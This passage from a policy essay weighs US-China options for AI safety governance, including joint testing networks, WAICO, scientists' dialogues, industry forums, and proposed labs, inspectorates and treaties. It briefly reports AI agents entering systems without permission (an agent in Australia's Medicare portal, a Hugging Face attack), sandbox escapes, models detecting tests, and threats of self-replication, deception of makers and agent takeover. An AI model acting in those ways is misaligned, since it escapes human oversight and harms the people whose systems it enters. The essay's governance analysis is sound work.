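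Those faults matter because they could make a dangerous model look safe. A broken computer in a test of whether a model hacks well enough to need special controls could lead a government to approve a model it should have held back. The same fault in a school maths test would only lower the model's score by a few points.

### Who runs the tests

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) went through the reports on all three exercises to see what each institute had done. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform. The reports don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise.

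Canada is rich, so money can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that some members may have preferred to specialise, and that the reports may leave out some of their work. But they found that the AI judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India isn't a member of the network. Kenya is, and could have noticed the problem with Kiswahili, but it did not control the judges.

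The division of labour would matter much more if China joined. China would be unlikely to accept the results of a test that American or British officials had run on their own computers, and the United States would be unlikely to accept the results of a Chinese test. Each would want to run the test itself, which requires either an open-weight model or a form of protected evaluation that is still being piloted.

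Adan and colleagues found no fourth joint test by October 2026. The network has instead been writing down what it learned. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that testers should decide what they are testing for before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. Members hadn't agreed on how much information to share or how to test a whole AI system with its tools and safeguards, rather than the model alone.

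In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's full capabilities, and find mistakes. The Canadian institute also argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold data on weapons and the most effective ways to defeat safeguards. Knight and Singer would draw a similar line for sharing between the United States and China, so the network's guidance could be a reasonable starting point for talks with Beijing. The guidance is public, and Chinese testers can use it without joining the network.

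The guidance is voluntary, though. The network plans to work on agents next, and has not announced a joint programme of alignment research.

### The organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Chinese Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Xi Jinping praised it the next day at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founding members, which do not include the United States.

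WAICO's founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The Standard's *World AI Cooperation Organisation launched with 29 countries signing in Shanghai* describes it as an independent body that promotes cooperation and global governance. It now has members and a headquarters, but neither account mentions a budget, a testing laboratory or any power over developers. Xi presented the organisation as a response to the needs of developing countries, which suggests that it will put at least as much emphasis on spreading AI as on controlling it.

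WAICO could still be useful for safety. Many of its members will use Chinese models, and an organisation in Shanghai could persuade Chinese developers to test those models in more languages or to report incidents abroad. But of the founding members Xinhua names, only China has companies near the frontier, and an agreement within WAICO wouldn't affect OpenAI or Anthropic.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the organisation at its launch. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". That principle is fair because AI affects everyone, but it conflicts with the practical case for starting with the United States and China. Twenty-nine countries can give an agreement legitimacy, but the few that build frontier models have to exercise the restraint. Neither the UN nor WAICO has found a way to combine that legitimacy with restraint.

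### Scientists who meet anyway

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Western and Chinese scientists together since October 2023. They have no official authority. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, arranges the meetings, and participants sign a joint statement at the end. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, have all signed at least one.

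The scientists' requests have become more specific. At the first meeting, in England, they asked governments to register the most capable models and called for at least a third of AI research spending to go to safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines that no AI should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, deceiving its makers, and carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. The Hugging Face attack came close to the last of these, although the damage may not have been serious enough to cross the line.

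Scientists meeting in Venice in September 2024 described AI safety as a global public good. They wanted each country to have an authority that would register models and handle incidents, with an international body to connect these authorities. Under their proposal, developers of models above certain thresholds would have to present a safety case. In Shanghai in July 2025, they concentrated on keeping advanced AI aligned and under human control, and asked for red lines that outsiders could verify.

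The scientists who sign these statements call for more than any government has agreed to, but they wouldn't have to give up a lead in AI or admit inspectors themselves. The meetings are probably most useful for working out proposals that officials can adopt later.

### Companies that share warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes advice on testing and safeguards, and it helped create a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

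The forum's members know more about frontier models than any government, and they could warn one another within hours about a new way for agents to escape from a sandbox. But no Chinese company belongs to it, so a warning would reach DeepSeek or Alibaba only if someone published it. American companies would also find it legally and politically difficult to share safety information with them through the forum while the US government is trying to keep American technology from China. The forum also can't punish a member that ignores its advice.

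### Both powers, or access to the models

The bodies that include both the United States and China work mostly from published evidence, and those with access to frontier models do not include China. Bengio's two panels could tell both governments what is known about alignment, and the institutes could help design a test, but neither could settle a dispute between American and Chinese officials about a particular model.

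| Body | Are both powers in it? | Access to frontier models | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Scientists from both; Washington opposed the appointments | None of its own | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to both | None | None |
| AI summits | Both attend; they don't always sign | None | None; promises are voluntary |
| International AI Safety Report | Both at first; Washington did not endorse the 2026 edition | None of its own | None |
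| Network of institutes, including CAISI | United States only | Some members, by agreement with developers | None |
| WAICO | China only | None announced | None announced |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists from both | None | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | American companies only | Each member has its own models | None |

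## What new institution could coordinate the work?

An institution that coordinated AI safety between the United States and China could do research, set tests, handle incidents, inspect developers, and decide whether a company may deploy a system. Existing bodies do only some of the research and test-setting.

The jobs are hard to combine in one institution. Researchers want to publish, while inspectors have to keep most of what they see secret. A laboratory that has spent two years building a model is badly placed to judge its safety. A company will report a near miss more readily to an office that only passes on warnings than to one that can ban its product. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, describes proposals that therefore borrow functions from several older institutions.

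| Design | Research | Tests | Incidents | Inspection | Deployment decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US-China laboratory | Yes, on its own frontier models | Its own models | Its own | No | Its own models |
| Open research centre | Yes | Could develop them | No | No | No |
| Inspectorate | A little | Sets standards | Could receive reports | Yes | No |
| Conditional treaty | No | Yes | Only indirectly | Yes | Can require a pause |

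### A laboratory that both countries own

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading AI lab from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek". Both governments would direct their AI investments to the joint lab until it had more compute than anyone else, and it would hire the best researchers from both countries. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The two countries would also split inference compute, the processing power that runs finished models, roughly equally, because a country with hardly any chips could run only a few copies of even the best model.

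Goldstein and Salib propose that rival countries share a joint laboratory that is the best in the world. They think a country that falls behind in a race for decisive military technology may attack before its rival finishes. They reject disarmament because they expect frontier models to matter even more for medicine and science than for war, and neither country will give up those benefits. But a model is computer code, so the leading country can give its rival a copy at almost no cost. If both countries always had the best model, neither could use it to dominate the other. A promise to share isn't credible, since either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one. With the joint laboratory, each country would know it already had the best model.

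Only the laboratory's superiority stops either state from running a secret rival, and that is weak protection. If each country kept back a tenth of its compute, neither could compete with the laboratory from scratch, but each would have the laboratory's latest model and researchers who helped to build it. A secret project would only have to improve on that model, and even a short lead might be valuable if AI is speeding up AI research. To look for secret projects, the laboratory would therefore need inspectors, and the plan doesn't provide for them.

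The laboratory would also remove less of the motive to race than Goldstein and Salib suggest. They expect it to develop AI more responsibly, but it would protect both countries only while it stayed ahead of Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and every other developer. It could slow down only as much as its lead allowed, unless the two governments also slowed the other companies.

The American and Chinese governments and the owners of both companies would have to consent. The United States would also have to reverse much of its chip policy. Since it has most of the world's compute, splitting all inference compute equally would transfer an enormous amount to China. If the split covered only the laboratory's own chips, the United States could run many more copies of the shared model on its other chips.

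The laboratory needs complete access to both companies' methods, the kind of sharing that Bucknall and colleagues would rate as most dangerous. But it is the only one of the four designs in which American and Chinese scientists would align a frontier model together. Both countries' versions would still inherit any flaw in the base model, and further training in either country could weaken the alignment the scientists had agreed on.

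### A centre for research

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several plans for an international laboratory with more members. Tolga Bilge's proposed laboratory would have the sole right to train models using more than 10²³ operations, up to a fixed ceiling, and would also work on alignment. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil set the threshold for their laboratory at 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more operations than either threshold, so either laboratory would take over work that companies already do.

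People often call such plans a "CERN for AI", but CERN never had a monopoly. European states founded it to build machines that few of them could afford alone, and neither superpower was among the founders. The leading AI developers can pay for their own research and want to beat one another, so they have much less reason to hand their work over. An exclusive laboratory would need inspectors to make sure they handed it over.

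A more useful precedent for rivals is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), where American and Soviet scientists worked together during the Cold War. McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, traces the idea to the White House in 1966, when President Lyndon Johnson wanted to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. Twelve national organisations founded the institute in October 1972, and it opened in a castle near Vienna. Its scientists studied problems shared by all industrial countries, such as energy, pollution and water supply.

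The United States and the Soviet Union each paid a third of the budget, and the other members shared the rest. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* reported that members of Congress liked the plan better once they heard that the Soviets would match the American money. The director was American and the chairman of the council was Soviet. Each bloc could in effect veto important decisions, but the first director, Howard Raiffa, recalled only one real vote, on where to put the institute.

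The hardest political problem was East Germany, which Moscow wanted to include and Washington didn't recognise. The negotiators solved it by making the institute formally non-governmental, with scientific academies as members and governments providing the funding. An AI centre might include Taiwan in the same way. Beijing objects to Taiwan joining intergovernmental bodies, but the island's chip engineers would be very useful in verification research.

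In 1970 the Soviets also hinted that the centre might have to be exempt from the American embargo on computers. The Americans chose not to take the hint seriously, and the Soviets dropped it. China would probably press harder for an exemption, because an AI centre could do little without good chips.

IIASA dealt with espionage by doing no confidential research, and Raiffa never locked his office. Still, in 1981 a British magazine accused a Soviet official at the institute of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it and resigned. The following year the Reagan administration withdrew its support, citing Soviet abuse of the institute and martial law in Poland, among other reasons. A private American academy took over the American membership and raised 57 per cent of the dues for 1983, while the Soviet side paid as much as the year before. McDonald, who worked at IIASA, thinks the institute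 would have been much less likely to survive with only two members.

But the founders had agreed very early to avoid strategic subjects. In 1974 the council even rejected a summer project on the law of the sea as too political. So the institute is good evidence that rivals can study shared problems, but it gives little reason to expect them to share a technology that might decide a war.

An AI centre on these lines could work with open-weight models and small models deliberately trained to misbehave. It could study how monitors fail, how models detect tests, and how to measure what a data centre is doing. Governments could consent to this fairly easily, since the scientists wouldn't need access to frontier models. But their findings might not hold for those models, and the companies might ignore them. Publication would also be harder than at IIASA, which avoided government approval by printing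 a note that each paper gave only its author's views. Alignment research can make a model more capable, so the US government would probably insist on reading some papers before publication.

### Inspectors and what they can compel

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The new agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance, and help countries share the benefits of AI. Sharing benefits matters because the IAEA offers countries something in return for inspections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament.

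Belfield would build the agency in five stages. First, national institutes would test frontier models; second, they would develop their network; and third, governments would agree on standards at the AI summits. The fourth stage would be monitoring, starting with checks on whether companies had published what they promised, and the fifth would be trial inspections of data centres. The first two stages have happened, though the second went ahead without China. The third has stalled because the summits have turned towards investment and access.

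Belfield would give countries a reason to join by letting only those with certified safety rules import advanced chips. This could strongly influence a country that wants to build its first large data centre. It would have some effect on China, though Beijing would rather build up its own chip industry. It would have very little effect on the United States, because American companies design most of the chips.

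The nuclear agency's inspection powers are limited. According to the IAEA, routine inspectors may visit only agreed points through which nuclear material is expected to flow. If a state's information is inadequate, the agency may carry out a special inspection under agreed procedures. States that accept an Additional Protocol give inspectors much wider access, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if inspectors are already at the site.

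But inspectors can't force their way in. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and it exists because the older rules failed. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* describes how annual inspections of Iraq's declared sites almost entirely missed a large secret weapons programme, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. When the agency finds a violation, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council, as it did with North Korea in 1993 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021), but North Korea still tested a bomb 13 years later.

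Nuclear inspectors in Iran were most useful while the country was getting something for its cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reports that Iran ignored most of what the Security Council demanded between 2006 and 2010. It then accepted tighter limits in a 2015 deal that lifted sanctions, and official reports indicated that it kept to them until July 2019, more than a year after Trump withdrew the United States from the deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency stopped almost all its inspection work in Iran on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked the country.

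An AI agency would have even less power over the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because each can veto action by the Security Council. If China closed a data centre to inspectors, the agency could report it, but the United States would have to decide how to respond.

AI is also harder to keep count of than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that there is no equivalent for AI capabilities. Belfield answers a similar objection by pointing out that large training runs for frontier models take huge amounts of visible equipment and energy. But he concedes that his case weakens if developers learn to train good models with less compute or across scattered sites.

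Robert Trager and others have proposed a less intrusive version, which would certify countries instead of inspecting each company. Inspectors would check whether a country's regulator was enforcing the agreed standards, and certified countries would restrict AI trade with uncertified ones. Companies would reveal less to foreigners, but countries would have to trust each other's regulators.

### Who gives up an advantage first?

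In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations for putting atomic energy under international control. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would destroy its bombs once the controls were working.

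The Soviet Union instead proposed that everyone ban and destroy the bombs first and work out the controls later, and it refused to give up its veto. Both governments had sensible reasons to refuse the other's plan. The Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors and abandon their bomb project while America still had its weapons, and America would have had to disarm on the word of a closed dictatorship. Baruch's plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

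To Beijing, a proposal that China limit training while the United States keeps its export controls would mean freezing China's progress while it was behind, in return for a promise that the controls might end. A joint laboratory has the reverse problem, because the United States would hand over its best methods on the first day, before it knew whether China was running a secret project.

The two countries could get around this by exchanging small things at the same time. For example, each could let the other's engineers meter one of its data centres, and Washington could license a limited number of chips for the Chinese site. If China expelled the engineers, the deliveries would stop, and neither side would have lost much. If both sides kept to the deal, the next exchange could be larger. This works for chips and visits, which a government can later withhold, but not for an alignment method,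 which a government can't take back once it has shared it.

The United States may also have less to gain from waiting than it did in 1946. Chinese developers usually catch up within months, so a lead that Washington could bargain with today may soon be worth little. But an official who expects self-improving AI to widen the lead will choose to wait.

### A treaty with a trigger

Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a treaty that regulates a model only if its training uses more than a set amount of compute. Above that threshold, public safety institutes would examine the model at intervals during development and would have access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. An international body might carry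 out inspections, but governments would enforce the rules. The treaty would need both the United States and China to take part.

A 2025 commentary in the South China Morning Post proposes a conditional AI treaty, with Trump and Xi signing first and China joining the network of safety institutes. Controls on compute would then apply to both countries on equal terms, replacing those that Washington now imposes alone. The commentary argues that this treaty avoids the dispute over when dangerous AI will arrive, because the restrictions begin only when a model comes close to being a threat. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 can therefore both sign.

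Checks during development would also cover the stage when the 2026 break-ins happened. But the trigger depends on a measurement that nobody can make well. Proposals for the compute threshold range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and Scholefield and colleagues leave the number to the institutes. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, says that a model that fails a test of biology knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A Chinese official could fairly object to halting a project worth billions because of such a test.

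Miotti and Wasil would make the developer prove that its model is safe, as companies must in other hazardous industries. This is safer because a doubtful result would count against deployment. It would also make the treaty much stricter, since no developer can yet explain how its model produces its outputs.

The treaty also needs a rule for what happens when the institutes disagree, and Scholefield and colleagues don't provide one. If every institute had to approve, China and America could hold up each other's models. If a majority decided, China would be joining a network of ten members, many of them American allies, that could outvote it. If each institute judged only its own country's companies, other countries would have little reason to trust its judgment. This last arrangement is quite likely, because governments may not let foreign testers look inside their best models. A compromise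 would let a foreign institute demand a second test, through a form of protected evaluation, but not block a model indefinitely.

Even a good voting rule might fail the first time it is applied to a real case. The treaty restricts a developer most when its model is unusually powerful, which is also when the developer's government would gain most from leaving. The other government would have to notice this in time to respond.

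### How long the precedents took

Counting from the first serious proposal or the start of talks, the older institutions took between four and seventeen years to begin work.

| Institution | Start of the effort | In operation or in force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 1949 | 1954 | 5 |
| IIASA | 1966 | 1972 | 6 |
| IAEA | 1953, after the Baruch Plan had failed | 1957 | 4, or 11 from Baruch |
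| Chemical Weapons Convention, a precedent for surprise inspections | 1980 | 1997 | 17 |

The joint laboratory has no close precedent, and the conditional treaty has only a rough one, the chemical convention. The nuclear agency began with rules for research reactors and small power reactors, and it didn't get the Additional Protocol until 1997, forty years after it opened. Belfield expects his proposed agency to take years or decades.

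Some of the delay was avoidable. Raiffa recalled that the IIASA negotiators argued for six months about whether the charter should say "advanced societies" or "modern societies", then spent another three persuading French lawyers to accept the chosen phrase. Washington and Beijing already use different names for AI. Crises over Berlin and the expulsion of Soviet diplomats from Britain caused other delays, and a dispute over Taiwan could delay AI talks too.

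If Amodei is even roughly right about how soon a swarm of agents could take over the internet, none of these institutions would be ready. The two governments would have to rely on whatever their existing institutes and the incident channel could do by then, so they have good reason to staff the channel before negotiating a treaty.

### Countries without a frontier model

Scher and colleagues want only the United States and China on their council at first because a small group can respond more quickly. The campaign group PauseAI also puts those two first, followed by the EU. A universal body would give a vote to many governments that have no frontier developer to restrain. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that organisations like the UN are often ill-suited to dealing directly with private companies, which own nearly all the American models.

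But two countries can't track chips without the Netherlands and Taiwan, and they can't control who runs open-weight models elsewhere. IIASA's history also suggests that a body with two members is fragile. When the US government withdrew, Britain's Royal Society left too, but the other members kept the institute going until the United States returned.

An agreement between Trump and Xi would also raise a question of fairness. Australians would have no say in it, just as they had none in how OpenAI trained the agent that entered their Medicare portal. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* finds the same weakness in the nuclear system, where the five permanent members of the Security Council keep weapons that they forbid to others, and the countries under inspection have little influence over enforcement. Those countries have objected to this for decades. Scher and colleagues expect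 to add states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", a standard that might admit the Netherlands but probably not Kenya.

Researchers call many of the countries in between "middle powers". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars haven't settled what the term means or whether these countries should pass their own laws on general-purpose AI models. Middle powers seem to have made few proposals for acting together on frontier AI. France came closest before the 2025 Paris summit, when Anne Bouverot, who led the summit, called for a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. Researchers at Oxford have suggested regional safety institutes for countries that can't afford their own, which would at least let a group of African or South-East Asian states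 check a model in their own languages.

Smaller states could also make incident reporting a condition of access to their markets. The EU already requires some incident reports from foreign developers, and Australia has decided to require them too. Twenty countries could adopt a shared rule that a company must warn any member country within two days of finding that its agent has entered a system there. They wouldn't need permission from the US or China. OpenAI might give up its customers in one small country to avoid such a rule, but it probably wouldn't give them up in all twenty.

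A two-country start therefore makes the most sense for inspections and limits on training, where Washington and Beijing have the most to give up and other countries could do little to make them comply. It makes the least sense for reporting incidents, such as the one involving Australia's Medicare portal. Australia needed to hear about that incident long before Beijing did, and telling Australia would not have required Washington or Beijing to give up an advantage.
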